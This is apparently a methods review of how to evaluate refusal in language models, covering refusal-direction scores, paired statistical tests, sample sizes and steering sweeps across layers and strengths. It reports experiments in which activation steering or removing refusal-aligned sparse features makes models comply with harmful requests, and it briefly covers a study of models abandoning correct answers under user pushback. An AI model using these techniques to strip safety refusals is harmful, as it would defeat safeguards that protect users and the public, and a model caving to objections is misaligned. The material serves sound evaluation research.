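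However, a score from one format cannot predict behaviour in the other. An evaluator who measured the score on open-ended questions and then ran a multiple-choice benchmark would expect refusals that did not occur. The instruction to reply with a letter caused most of this difference. Adding it to questions that Llama usually refused reduced the probability of a typical refusal opening from about 0.5 to 0.05, whereas telling the model only that the question was multiple-choice left the probability at 0.34 or higher. The evaluator therefore needs to measure the score on the exact prompt used in the benchmark, including any instructions about the answer format.

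The same results show a problem with fixed thresholds. The study's harmful reference prompts had an average similarity of about 0.34, so a threshold halfway between their average and that of the harmless prompts would be about 0.185. Even the open-ended questions that Llama usually refused averaged well below that. Such a threshold would miss most of these refusals, even if the score ranked the questions correctly. AUROC does not detect this kind of error, but comparing predicted with observed refusal rates would.

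The score was much less informative for Qwen3-8B. The similarities were close to zero in both formats, although the model refused some of the open-ended questions. The comparison included only 67 refused questions, and the researchers treat the Qwen result as suggestive. They estimated the direction from another dataset, so it may have been a poor match for these questions.

In *Question, Then Affirm*, Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026) changed the form of a request without asking for a different kind of answer. They tested Qwen3.5-VL-27B on 108 matched sets of prompts, each expressing a harmful claim as a statement, as a question, and as a question followed by an affirmation. The affirmation commits the speaker to the claim again, so the last form means nearly the same as the original statement.

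The model refused 29.6% of the statements, 8.3% of the questions and 19.4% of the affirmed questions. The affirmation, which restored the meaning of the statement, therefore reversed about half of the fall in refusals. In 105 additional samples, the projection onto a refusal direction fell in 99 when the statement became a question, and the affirmation reversed 63% of the fall. The projection and the refusal rate thus changed roughly together, but neither fully tracked the meaning of the request.

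In 13 sets, the model refused the statement but neither of the other forms. In all 13, its output for the affirmed question still endorsed the original claim. A score that measured only the harmfulness of the completed message would wrongly predict refusals in such cases.

Xu and colleagues also measured how well a difference-in-means direction predicted natural refusals on held-out prompts. The AUC first exceeded 0.95 at layer 31 of 64 and reached 0.996 to 0.998 at layers 50 to 55. A simple classifier could tell the three forms of prompt apart almost perfectly from layer 1, so information about how a request is phrased was available many layers before the signal that predicted refusal.

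These AUCs are far higher than those for a single direction with harmfulness held fixed. The 27-billion-parameter model is larger, and the best layers are late, where the activation may already reflect the first words of the reply. The claims probably also differ in severity, which would make some refusals easier to predict. Without AUCs computed within each of the three forms and among claims of similar severity, the result is strong evidence that a single direction can predict refusals on a set of related prompts, but weaker evidence that it can predict which of several equally harmful prompts the model will refuse.

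### Refusals decided during the reply

A score at the last prompt token reflects only what the model has computed before it starts to write. Whether that is enough to predict refusal depends partly on how closely the opening of a reply determines the rest.

Sometimes a reply's first word is closely linked to whether the model refuses. In the open-ended replies in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, 99.5% of Llama's refusals began with "I", compared with 1.7% of its other replies. A score that predicted the first word would predict nearly all of these refusals. However, the researchers identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", so they would tend to miss refusals with unusual openings.

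The link was weaker in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*. When the researcher steered Qwen3-1.7B towards refusal on 30 questions it had answered wrongly, nearly every reply started with words typical of its refusals, such as "As of". But only about 30% of the replies ended as refusals, and most of the others gave an answer. Supplying the opening words without changing the activations had about the same effect. This suggests that the steering mainly determined how a reply began, rather than whether the model refused.

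The experiment shows that an activation can favour a refusal opening without determining whether the model ultimately refuses. The two-thirds result doesn't mean that natural refusal openings lead to answers that often. Without steering, the model used a refusal opening for every question it refused, but for only 10% of those it answered wrongly. The experiment covered refusals due to missing knowledge in a small model, and safety refusals may be more stable.

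Labelling the opening and the complete reply separately would show how much the difference between them matters in a given test. If the score predicts refusal openings well but complete refusals poorly, the model is probably switching between refusing and complying partway through its replies. If it predicts neither, the problem is more likely to be the direction, layer or token position. A reply that opens with a refusal and then complies should count as an answer in the main analysis, even if the score correctly predicted the opening.

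With reasoning models, the evaluator can take one score at the end of the prompt and another at the end of the reasoning. The later score may be more accurate, but by then the model may have already written that it will refuse. A fair comparison would therefore include a classifier that reads the same text. The later score also should not count as a prediction made before generation.

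## Comparing refusals on the same prompts with and without an intervention

To test the intervention claim, an evaluator compares the refusal rates with and without the intervention on the same prompts. The comparison often uses fewer than a hundred prompts, so the conclusion can depend on how the evaluator calculates the uncertainty.

Jiang and colleagues, who also built the dissociated models, surveyed five released models. In one test, they gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 60 harmful requests while adding a vector to its activations at the middle layer. The vector pointed from the model's average activation on harmful prompts towards its average on harmless ones, and was 6% as long as a typical activation. The model complied with 16 requests (27%). When they instead added a random vector of the same length, it complied with 8 (13%).

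### The uncertainty in a single rate

The familiar 95% interval for a rate $\hat p$ measured on $n$ prompts is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

The Wald interval relies on the central limit theorem, according to which averages of many independent results follow a roughly normal distribution. If a model complies with 0 of 60 requests, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that 60 prompts are enough to prove the model never complies.

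The Wilson interval avoids this problem. With $z = 1.96$, it is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

If a model complies with 0 of 60 requests, the lower end of the interval is 0 and the upper end simplifies to $z^2/(n+z^2)$, which is 3.84 / 63.84, or 6.0%. The model's true compliance rate could therefore be up to 6%. Lowering the upper end to 1% would take about 380 requests with no compliant replies.

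Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several kinds of interval on simulated evaluations with known true rates. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short, while Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian ones came close to the intended coverage even in small samples. The choice between those two matters little here. For 0 of 60, the upper limit is 6.0% with a Wilson interval and 5.9% with a Bayesian interval that starts from a uniform prior.

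For Qwen, the Wilson intervals are 17% to 39% under the directed push and 7% to 24% under the random push. Their overlap does not settle whether the two rates differ, because both came from the same prompts.

### What pairing adds

Suppose an evaluator treats the paired results as if they came from two separate groups of 60 prompts. The standard error of the difference is then 7.2 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 27 points. A standard test of two proportions gives p = 0.07, so the evaluator would probably report no significant effect.

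Jiang and colleagues also report how many prompts had different outcomes under the two pushes. Eight prompts led to compliance only under the directed push, and none did so only under the random push. Together with the totals, this gives the full table:

| | Complied under random push | Did not comply under random push |
|---|---|---|
| Complied under directed push | 8 | 8 |
| Did not comply under directed push | 0 | 44 |

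Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the uncertainty from the difference on each prompt. Here the difference $d_i$ is 1 if the model complied only under the directed push, −1 if it complied only under the random push, and 0 if the outcome was the same. The paired standard error is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i - \bar d)^2}$$

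where $\bar d$ is the average difference, 8/60 or 13.3 points. The standard error comes to 4.4 points, and the 95% interval is about 5 to 22 points. Pairing helps because some requests are easier than others to get an answer to, whichever way the evaluator pushes. Subtracting the two outcomes on each prompt removes much of that shared variation. In this example, an unpaired design would need about 2.7 times as many prompts to be equally precise.

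McNemar's test gives the matching p-value. Let $b$ be the number of prompts that led to compliance only under the first condition and $c$ the number that did so only under the second. If the two conditions have the same effect, each changed prompt is equally likely to fall in either group, like a fair coin toss. The exact two-sided p-value is

$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

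capped at 1. For Qwen, $b = 8$ and $c = 0$, so p is 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 0.008, which matches the published value. At twice the strength, the split was 11 to 0 and p was 0.001.

With many changed prompts, an approximation is enough:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

The evaluator compares this value with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. The software library described in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) uses the exact test for fewer than 25 changed pairs and this approximation for 25 or more.

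The totals alone are not enough to run McNemar's test. If no request had succeeded under both pushes, the 16 successes under the directed push and the 8 under the random push would have given a split of 16 to 8 and a p of 0.15. A paper that reports two rates should therefore also report $b$ and $c$.

The small p-value accounts for the choice of prompts but not for the choice of random direction, because Jiang and colleagues used only one random direction. They also estimated the steering direction from the same 60 harmful requests, along with 16 harmless ones, so the effect could be somewhat smaller on new requests. And they tested several models and steering strengths, which makes one small p-value less surprising.

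### The other released checkpoints

The survey covered four safety-trained models and Dolphin, a Llama 3 model that its developers had tuned to comply. One of the four, Llama 3 8B RR, had extra training to make its internal representations more robust. Besides steering, Jiang and colleagues applied a perturbation optimised separately for each prompt and a random perturbation of the same size. The table shows the share of the 60 harmful requests that each model complied with.

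| Model | No intervention | Directed steering, 6% | Random steering, 6% | Optimised perturbation | Random perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Llama 3 8B RR | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15% | 27% | 13% | 23% | 15% |
| Dolphin 2.9 (Llama 3 8B) | 73% | 80% | 83% | 92% | 87% |

Only Qwen's steering result was significant in a paired test. Qwen's optimised perturbation produced 14 compliant replies and the random one produced 9 (p = 0.23). An exact test gives that p-value if eight prompts changed towards compliance and three changed away from it. Steering also moved eight prompts towards compliance, but the three changes in the other direction make chance a much more plausible explanation for the perturbation result.

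For Llama 3 8B, the percentages correspond to five compliant replies under directed steering and one under random steering. The exact p-value is at least 0.125, its value if only four prompts had different outcomes under the two conditions, all in the same direction. In that case, the paired standard error would give an interval of 0.3 to 13 points, which excludes zero even though the exact test is not significant. The standard error formula is unreliable with so few changes. Bowyer and colleagues likewise found that paired intervals based on the central limit theorem were too narrow in small samples, and recommend a Bayesian paired model instead.

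Dolphin already complied with most requests, so there was little room for any push to increase compliance, and random pushes raised it about as much as directed ones. The survey is weak evidence that released models share the hidden weakness of the constructed ones, because it found only one modest effect, in the safety-trained model that was already the most willing to comply.

### Paraphrases and repeated replies

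The formulas so far assume independent prompts, which several wordings of the same request are not.

If Qwen's 60 prompts had been ten requests in six wordings each, all eight changes could have come from just two requests. The exact test would still give p = 0.008 if the evaluator counted each prompt separately. But only two independent requests would have changed under the intervention, and two changes in the same direction give p = 0.5.

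Miller handles such groups with clustered standard errors. For a paired comparison, the formula can be written as

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\left(\sum_{i \in c}(d_{i} - \bar d)\right)^2}$$

where the inner sum covers all wordings of one request and the outer sum covers the requests. When wordings of a request change together, their deviations add up before squaring, so the standard error grows. In the invented case, it rises from 4.4 to 8.4 points, and the interval widens to between −3 and 30 points.

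The correction can be large in real data too. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 from the ordinary formula. On two other tests, clustering raised the standard error by 10% and 88%. But with few clusters, the corrected interval can still be too narrow. In the simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size.

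*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) compares models before and after fine-tuning, using six paraphrases of most questions. Its bootstrap resamples whole questions, keeping each question's paraphrases together. In six of its comparisons, the correlation among paraphrases multiplied the variance by between 0.9 and 3.0, a factor known as the design effect. At a design effect of 3.0, 180 paraphrased prompts are about as informative as 60 independent ones.

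Several sampled replies to one prompt also form a cluster. The evaluator can average them, so that $d_i$ is the difference between two compliance rates on that prompt. The paired formula then applies with $n$ equal to the number of prompts. McNemar's test doesn't apply because the differences can be fractions, but the evaluator can use a permutation test instead. This test randomly reverses the sign of each prompt's difference many times and counts how often the resulting average is at least as far from zero as the observed average. Chandrahas includes this test in the library.

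Sampling more replies per prompt reduces only part of the uncertainty. Miller gives an example in which the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across prompts. Sampling four replies per prompt instead of one halves the variance, but no number of replies can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of prompts. In a similar example, greedy decoding triples this remaining variance because it turns every intermediate probability into 0 or 1. Miller therefore advises against lowering the sampling temperature just to reduce noise. Greedy decoding is still appropriate when an evaluator wants to know how the model behaves under it.

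### Do refusals change more than other answers?

Even a clear paired effect might not be specific to refusal. An intervention may disturb the model generally, changing answers to arithmetic questions as often as it changes refusals. One way to check is to apply the same intervention to safety prompts and ordinary capability questions, then compare how often the outcomes change.

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) applied this design to a much milder disturbance. Servers often process several requests together in a batch. The batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and the resulting rounding differences are one reason replies vary even under greedy decoding. Kadadekar ran the same prompts under different batch conditions. The safety prompts were harmful requests, jailbreak prompts and bias questions,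 and the capability prompts tested knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness.

In three small models, safety outcomes changed in 0.51% of cases and capability outcomes in 0.14%, but most of the apparent safety changes were scoring errors. Kadadekar reviewed 63 candidate changes by hand and found that only 17 were real. The automatic scorer had often misread a reworded refusal as a change. The corrected safety rate was about 0.16%, close to the uncorrected capability rate, so the original difference does not show that refusals are especially fragile. The difference also did not generalise to a larger comparison of 15 models, where safety outcomes changed 0.94 times as often as capability outcomes.

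The review suggests checking the judge in steering experiments by reading the replies to prompts whose outcome changed. McNemar's test depends entirely on these prompts, and there are usually few of them. Qwen's result could be checked by reading 16 replies, two for each changed prompt. As with any check of a judge, the reader should not know which condition produced each reply and should also see some unchanged pairs. Kadadekar's review had only one reader, so even the corrected rate is uncertain.

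Kadadekar also tested whether rounding differences caused the changes. Among 55 prompts whose outcomes had appeared to change before, 22 changed again with the standard software, and none changed with a version that does the arithmetic the same way for every batch size. Kadadekar chose these prompts because they had seemed unstable, so the 22 out of 55 can't be used to estimate how often outcomes change in general. But the comparison is good evidence that rounding differences caused the changes in that setup, and a good reason to keep the batch size the same when testing an intervention on activations.

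Change rates for safety and capability prompts are not perfectly comparable. If a model is close to refusing many of the safety prompts but gives its answers to the capability questions with high probability, the same disturbance would change more refusals than answers. Including capability questions that the model only sometimes gets right makes the comparison more informative.

### When "no effect" is a finding

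A p-value above 0.05 can mean that an intervention has little effect or that the evaluator tested too few prompts. Null runs and equivalence tests help distinguish the two.

A null run compares the model with itself. Kaplan had every model configuration answer every question twice. On one set of questions, the two runs typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 configurations, about as many as chance would produce. If the intervals had excluded zero much more often, they would have been too narrow. For a steering experiment, the null run should use the steering software with a vector of length zero, so that it also includes any side effects of the software.

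An equivalence test asks whether the effect is smaller than a margin $m$ that the evaluator chose in advance. The evaluator calculates

$$\bar d \pm 1.645 \times \text{SE}_{\text{paired}}$$

which is a 90% interval, and concludes that the effect is negligible if the whole interval lies between $-m$ and $m$. The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.

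Suppose an evaluator sets a margin of 5 points for a negligible effect. If two of 60 prompts switch from refusal to compliance and two switch the other way, the average difference is zero and McNemar's p-value is 1. But the 90% interval extends 5.5 points in each direction, so the evaluator can't rule out an effect of 5 points. If seven of 200 prompts switch each way, the p-value is again 1, but the interval extends only 3.1 points in each direction. This is within the margin, so it is evidence that the effect is negligible.

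The same reasoning shows which null results in the survey of released models are inconclusive. Steering didn't change whether Gemma refused any of the prompts. The paired standard error is therefore zero and useless, but a 90% Wilson interval limits the share of prompts on which refusal would change to at most 4.3%. The net effect can't be larger than that share, so it falls within a 5-point margin. Llama 3 8B RR had the same result. For the original Llama 3 8B, an effect of 12 points remains possible, so its steering result is inconclusive.

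A finding of equivalence also applies only to the settings tested. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice that was 75% harmful and asked it questions about its own interests. With reasoning on, its rate of aligned answers was within 3 points of the rate for a version trained on correct advice. With reasoning off, the same model gave aligned answers 30 points less often. Kaplan's test on harmful requests was too small to support claims of equivalence, because with 35 HarmBench prompts it could not reliably detect changes smaller than 11 to 23 points.

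### How many prompts to use

The number of prompts needed depends on two quantities that the evaluator can estimate from a pilot run. One is the share of prompts expected to change in either direction, $\pi$. The other is the net change worth detecting, $\delta$, which is the share changing one way minus the share changing the other. Because each prompt's difference is −1, 0 or 1, its variance is $\pi - \delta^2$. Dropping the small second term and using Miller's general formula gives

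$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\pi}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{7.85\,\pi}{\delta^2}$$

for a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the effect. (Miller's own example, which asks for 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference, uses a variance of 1/9 where its assumptions imply 1/12. The corrected number is about 727.)

| Net change to detect | Prompts changing one way | Prompts changing the other way | Prompts needed |
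|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 10% | 0% | 79 |
| 10 points | 15% | 5% | 157 |
| 5 points | 5% | 0% | 157 |
| 5 points | 7.5% | 2.5% | 314 |
| 5 points | 12.5% | 7.5% | 628 |

The exact test can require somewhat more prompts. If background noise changes the outcome for 4% of prompts between identical greedy runs, half in each direction, detecting a further 5-point effect takes about 283 prompts instead of 157.

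With 60 prompts and all changes in one direction, an experiment has about an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 13 points, the size observed in Qwen. For an effect of 5 points, the chance is about 8%, because at least six prompts must change for the exact test to reach significance. The survey could therefore easily have missed small effects in the other models.

A similar calculation gives the number of prompts needed to show equivalence. If the true effect is zero and 4% of prompts change through noise alone, about 137 prompts give an 80% chance of confirming that the effect is within 5 percentage points. If the prompts include paraphrases, the evaluator should multiply this number by the design effect. A design effect of 3 would raise it to about 411, so writing new requests is usually a better use of effort than rewording old ones.

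## Checking that the result survives changes of strength and layer

In the Qwen experiment by Jiang and colleagues, the directed push had a clear effect at two strengths. But both comparisons used one layer and one random vector. The effect might disappear a few layers away, and a different random vector might have had as large an effect as the directed one.

A sweep repeats the paired comparison over a grid of layers and strengths. It can show that an effect is stable, but it also gives researchers many results to choose from, so they could pick a favourable one.

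### Setting up the sweep

The evaluator should express strength as a fraction of the typical activation norm at the layer where the vector enters:

$$\text{strength} = \frac{\lVert \alpha r \rVert}{\text{typical } \lVert x^{(l)} \rVert}$$

Suppose the typical norm is 50 at an early layer and 200 at a late one. A vector of length 10 then has a strength of 20% at the early layer and 5% at the late one. Norms usually grow with depth because every layer adds to the residual stream, so using the same length everywhere would tend to make late layers look unresponsive. Outliers can distort the typical norm. In Llama 3.1 8B, the token that marks the beginning of the text has an abnormally large norm, and Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) left it out when they rescaled the activations in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* The evaluator doesn't choose a strength for ablation, but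 can still measure how much it changes the activations relative to their norm.

The evaluator should also estimate a new direction at each layer tested, since a direction from layer 10 may represent something else at layer 20. Testing every third or fourth layer is usually enough for a first look.

At each layer, the sweep should test both adding and subtracting the direction. Adding it should raise the refusal rate, and subtracting it should lower the rate. If both lower it, the vector is probably just disrupting the model. Adding is best tested on harmless requests, or on requests the model refuses about half the time, so that the refusal rate has room to rise.

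Every setting also needs its own random-direction control, with the same layer, vector length and prompts. How much a random vector disturbs the model depends on its layer and length, so a control from one setting is a poor baseline for another.

### No effect, a working range, then broken text

The results usually fall into three ranges as the intervention gets stronger. Very weak interventions change almost nothing. Stronger ones change the model's behaviour while its text stays coherent, and even stronger ones make it produce repetitive or meaningless text.

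Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, ran a sweep of this kind on story writing. They trained a probe to predict whether the next event in a story would be social, meaning it would change the relations between characters. They then steered OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model, along the probe's direction at six strengths, set as multiples of the standard deviation of the projections. At each strength, they compared 100 stories per condition with unsteered stories generated from the same random seeds. The table gives the change in the average share of social events, in percentage points.

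| Strength | Adding the direction | Subtracting the direction | Adding a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.4 | +1.1 | +1.6 |
| 2 | +1.6 | −2.4 | −1.9 |
| 4 | +5.9 | −5.6 | −2.8 |
| 8 | +3.6 | −13.7 | −3.1 |
| 16 | +17.1 | −24.4 | −6.6 |
| 32 | +26.1 | −32.7 | −7.8 |

(The random-direction figures for the four lower strengths follow by subtraction from the published comparisons.)

At a strength of 8, subtracting the direction had a clear effect, but the 95% interval for the effect of adding it included zero. At 16, both adding and subtracting it worked, so an evaluator who tested only 8 might wrongly conclude that the direction works only when subtracted. At 32, adding it produced degenerate text in 5 of the 100 stories, and 7 contained no events, so 32 was probably near the upper limit of the usable range.

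A pilot with Gemma 4 31B shows why it is necessary to test both adding and subtracting the direction. At a strength of 8, adding it lowered the share of social events by 12 points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 14. Most of the steered stories were degenerate at that strength, and all of them were at 16 and 32. The scoring rule gave stories without events a share of zero. If the pilot had only subtracted the direction, the intervention would have seemed to work, with an effect that grew with strength.

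The two models also tolerated very different amounts of steering. A vector of length 0.36 ruined most of Gemma's stories, while OLMo wrote mostly normal ones with a vector of length 54. Measuring strength in standard deviations of the projection reduced this difference but didn't remove it, since Gemma's output became unusable at 8 standard deviations and OLMo's stayed mostly normal at 32.

The same curve appears in refusal experiments. Luo and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find features aligned with refusal in Gemma 2 9B and removed progressively larger sets of them. Among harmful requests that the model normally refused, the share with unsafe and coherent replies rose from 15% to 22%, then fell to 9%. By then, only 31% of all replies were coherent.

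Without a coherence check, it is easy to miss where the working range ends, and switching judges can reverse the trend. In the smaller Gemma 2 2B, removing more features raised the share of unsafe replies from 30% to 48% according to one judge. According to a second judge, which checks whether a reply carries out the request, the share fell from 12% with the smallest set removed to 1% with the largest. Both judges' figures exclude replies that an automatic check flagged as incoherent. Removing more features apparently produced more text that the first judge wrongly counts as unsafe.

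### How a single strength can reverse a comparison

The range of strengths that works can differ between two models. At a low strength, the model that responds sooner looks more sensitive, but its text may have broken down by the strength at which the other model starts to respond.

In experiments by Luo and colleagues, two Gemma 2 models switched order between two settings of the ordinary refusal direction. At the lowest setting, 43% of the 27B model's replies were unsafe and coherent, compared with 4% of the 9B model's. At three times that setting, the figures were 5% and about 15%, and only 6% of the 27B model's replies were still coherent.

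The settings were also not equivalent across the two models. The lowest setting changed the 27B model's activations, relative to their norm, about four times as much as the 9B model's. Even at three times that setting, the relative change in the 9B model was only about half of the 27B model's at the lowest setting. The comparison therefore covered different parts of the two models' curves. The 27B model's weights were also compressed to 4 bits, which may have made it more fragile.

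Measuring strength as a fraction of the activation norm would have exposed the mismatch, but two models at the same fraction can still be at different points on their curves. It is better to compare the whole curves. The evaluator can report the smallest fraction that changes each model's refusals by, say, 10 points, and the largest change each model reaches before its text breaks down.

### When a random direction changes behaviour

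A random direction can change a model's output, though evaluators often treat it as if it did nothing. In the OLMo experiment, a random direction lowered the share of social events by 6.6 points at a strength of 16 and 7.8 points at 32, and both 95% intervals excluded zero. The stories stayed coherent, so checking text quality alone would not have revealed the change.

Whether adding or subtracting the direction has the larger effect depends on the baseline. At a strength of 16, subtracting it had the larger effect compared with no steering (−24.4 points, against +17.1 for adding it), while adding it had the larger effect compared with the random direction (+23.7 points, against −17.8). Jung and colleagues report both comparisons, and the direction changed the stories in the intended way in both.

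In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) studied three models that answer questions about images. Every test question asked for something the image could not show, so the refusals were about missing evidence, not harm. The researchers built a direction from questions that each model had naturally refused or answered. Adding it raised refusals by 1.1 to 15.1 points in all 21 combinations of model and instruction, and the 95% interval excluded zero in 20 of them.

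The researchers used two controls. The first was a random vector of the same length. For the second, they shuffled the "refused" and "answered" labels within each category of question and recomputed the difference between the averages, so any remaining link to refusal is accidental. The shuffled direction is the more demanding control because it comes from real activations and so probably lies among the directions in which activations normally vary, while a random vector mostly points elsewhere.

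The real direction raised refusals by 4.9 to 11.9 points more than the controls did, and all 12 intervals excluded zero. Part of that difference arose because most of the controls slightly reduced refusals. In the case with the 11.9-point difference, the real direction raised refusals by 8.3 points over the unmodified model, and the random direction lowered them by 3.6. An evaluator should therefore report the effect relative to both the unmodified model and the controls.

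The result is good evidence that these directions have an effect that a typical disturbance does not. None of the models refused any of 704 requests to describe an image, so the directions did not make them refuse everything. But Suresh and colleagues used only one random and one shuffled direction per model, and tested those under only two of the seven instruction conditions.

Using more prompts doesn't make up for testing only one random direction. Suppose random directions change a model's refusal rate by amounts that average zero and have a standard deviation of 5 points. The effects of two random directions will differ by at least 10 points about 16% of the time, however many prompts the evaluator uses. A 10-point difference between the effects of the refusal direction and one random direction is therefore weak evidence.

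Testing several random directions shows how much their effects vary. If the refusal direction has a larger effect of the expected sign than each of 19 random directions, the one-sided p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. Reaching 0.01 takes 99 random directions. Testing that many at every setting in a sweep would take a lot of compute, so it makes sense to use a few at each setting and 99 only at a setting chosen in advance.

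The control also has to change the model's activations as much as the intervention does. Luo and colleagues removed equal numbers of refusal-aligned and random features from Gemma 2 27B. Removing the aligned features changed the activations about 14 times as much, probably because most of the random features were barely active on those prompts. Removing the random features had almost no effect on refusal, but the comparison was unfair because the change was so much smaller. In the 9B model, removing random features also left refusals nearly unchanged, but it damaged the model in other ways, reducing accuracy on school maths problems from 70% to 38%.

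### Matching where two interventions act

Sweeps can also help compare descriptions of the refusal signal. Researchers have proposed that a limited set of sparse-autoencoder features carries the signal. If so, removing those features should change refusals more than steering along a dense direction, which uses every coordinate, when the total change in activations is the same.

Luo and colleagues tested this by comparing the two methods at equal perturbation sizes. They first applied the ordinary direction at every layer, which they describe as standard, and removed the sparse features at one layer. Then they applied the ordinary direction at that layer only. In a third version, they also restricted the direction to combinations of the features that the sparse method had removed. The table shows the percentage-point increase in Gemma 2 9B's unsafe and coherent replies with the sparse method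 compared with the ordinary direction.

| Comparison with the sparse method | Smallest perturbation | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary direction at all layers | +9.4 | +10.4 | +6.6 |
| Ordinary direction at the same layer | −3.4 | −5.8 | −28.6 |
| Same layer, restricted to the removed features | −0.6 | −3.7 | −20.4 |

The sparse method went from doing better than the direction to doing worse once both acted at the same layer. Every interval except the one for −0.6 excluded zero. The two methods ranked the same under a second judge, with 14.5% for the sparse method and 38.2% for the same-layer direction at the largest perturbation. At that size, the sparse method also left the model 12 points worse at school maths.

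The original advantage came largely from the choice of baseline. Both methods used the same total perturbation, but the baseline spread it over dozens of layers, leaving little at each, while the sparse method applied all of it at one layer. Matching the total therefore did not make the comparison fair.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the ordinary direction had little effect at any strength tested. Replies that were both unsafe and coherent never exceeded 5.7%, even when the perturbation was more than twice as large as any produced by the sparse method. The sparse method's advantage was 30 to 38 points. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the way Llama represents refusal, but on this model they ran only the all-layer baseline, which had proved misleading for Gemma.

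That explanation is also doubtful because Wang, Miehling and colleagues found that a single direction could control safety refusals in the same Llama model. They estimated it from harmful and harmless prompts, whereas Luo and colleagues compared harmful prompts that the model refused with ones it answered. The failure is therefore probably specific to Luo and colleagues' direction and how they applied it. An evaluator who had run only that sweep could easily have concluded that the model has no usable refusal direction.

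The evaluator can also compare the side effects of two methods at strengths where their main effects are equal. On Gemma 2 9B, researchers chose strengths so that the sparse method and the all-layer direction each produced about 20% unsafe and coherent replies. At those strengths, the sparse method reduced maths accuracy by about 5 points more than the all-layer direction did.

The ranking can also depend on whether the intervention increases or reduces refusal. When Luo and colleagues increased refusal, the sparse method lowered harmful compliance more than the ordinary direction at every matched perturbation. But at the largest perturbation, the sparse method cut maths accuracy from 70% to 4%, while the ordinary direction left it at 68%.

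### The best layer for reading may not be the best for changing

The intervention should be run at several layers, not only the one where a probe predicts refusal best, because its effect can depend on how many layers follow. Few layers remain to act on a change made at a late layer, even if refusal is easy to read there, whereas a change made earlier passes through many layers that can amplify or undo it.

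The evidence specific to refusal is limited. In Gemma 2 9B, Luo and colleagues found one feature whose average activation differed by 1.83 standard deviations between refused and answered harmful prompts, so it is informative about refusal. Yet when they removed it, or any other single top-ranked feature, at most 4% of replies were both unsafe and coherent. Other features may carry the same information.

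They also removed equally large sets of refusal-aligned features at five layers in turn. The rate rose from 7.5% at the earliest layer to 29% at the latest, although the intervention at the earliest layer changed the activations most. An evaluator who tested only the earliest layer would have seen about a quarter of the largest effect. The scan measured only changes in behaviour, so it doesn't show whether the later layers are also better for reading.

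The other studies concern different behaviours. In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) compared reading and steering in speech recognition models, which make more mistakes for some groups of speakers than for others. In the 24-layer part of Whisper that they studied, a probe identified the speaker's recorded sex best at layer 9, but steering reduced errors most at layer 23. Across all layers, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the benefit of steering was 0.004. In another model, HuBERT, the best layer for the speaker's age was 13 for reading and 12 for steering, and the correlation was 0.64. Reading and steering can therefore agree on the best layer, at least approximately, but an evaluator can't assume that they will.

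Bourrel and colleagues also measured whether each change lasted. In one test on a third model, steering raised the share of male speakers that the next layer's probe classified as female from 8% to almost 100%. Later layers undid the change, and by the last layer the share was 41%, compared with 40% without steering. The model also made slightly more errors than before. In refusal experiments too, measuring the displacement at several later layers can help distinguish an intervention that faded from one that persisted without affecting the reply.

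In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) studied medical questions that Llama 3.1 8B usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after a long chain of reasoning. A probe distinguished these errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy. None of 29 steering configurations clearly improved the answers to 1,273 questions. Across individual questions, the correlation between the probe's confidence and the effect of steering was −0.002.

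That gap is smaller than it sounds, because always guessing the more common kind of error would have been right 66.7% of the time. The probe got this result by reading the end of the finished reply. When it read the end of the prompt instead, its accuracy was only 54.4%, compared with 50% for guessing, so it found little signal before the model began reasoning.

Liu checked the software by using it to steer refusal, which did work (p = 0.008, one-sided). Liu also reports that most of the error direction overlapped with a general difference between correct and incorrect reasoning, while almost none of a refusal direction did. Refusal may therefore be easier to steer than medical errors, but this comparison covers only two behaviours.

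In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) studied capitulation, where a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. They estimated a capitulation direction in each of eight models and ablated it in three.

| Model | AUROC at the best layer | Change in capitulation after ablation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
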